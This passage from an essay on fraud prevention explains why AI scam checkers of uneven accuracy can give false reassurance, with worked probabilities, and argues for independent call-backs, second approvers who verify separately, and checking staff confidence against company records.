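AI scam checkers make this problem worse. They are fast, they don't get tired, and asking one embarrasses nobody, but their accuracy varies widely and users can't easily tell a good one from a bad one. When Heiding and colleagues asked two models from 2024 to judge the AI-written emails from their trial, one flagged all of them and the other only 15%. Suppose a clerk thinks an email has a 50% chance of being phishing, and her checker never flags genuine mail. If the checker catches 99% of fakes, its all-clear lowers the chance of phishing to about 1%. If it catches 15%,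 the all-clear lowers the chance only to about 46%. A clerk who mistakes the second checker for the first will be almost certain the email is genuine when the chance of that is only about 54%.

Current models are much better than those of 2024, but even better models can't always detect an impersonation from the message alone. An email from a colleague's hijacked account may contain nothing wrong, and reading it won't reveal whether the director wants the payment. A checker is safest as an extra alarm. Its warning is a good reason to stop, but a request that the rule covers still needs the phone call even when the checker finds nothing wrong.

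Collective efficacy fits the New York bank case better than any individual belief, since the organisation refused the payment even after the employee had approved it. Fideuram also had two senior people involved, but the fraudsters had prepared each to vouch for the other. If two approvers would each independently be deceived by 20% of frauds, only 4% would deceive both. If the second merely asks whether the first has agreed, 20% still succeed, and both approvers may feel safer because there is a second signature. The second approver needs to phone someone whom neither the first approver nor the caller has suggested.

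A company that already asks staff how certain they are that they can ring back could also ask how certain they are that the help desk would give a correct answer in time, and that colleagues would stop a payment they had wrongly approved. The company can check both answers against its own records. If staff are 90% certain that the help desk answers within an hour, but it usually takes a day, the help desk needs fixing.
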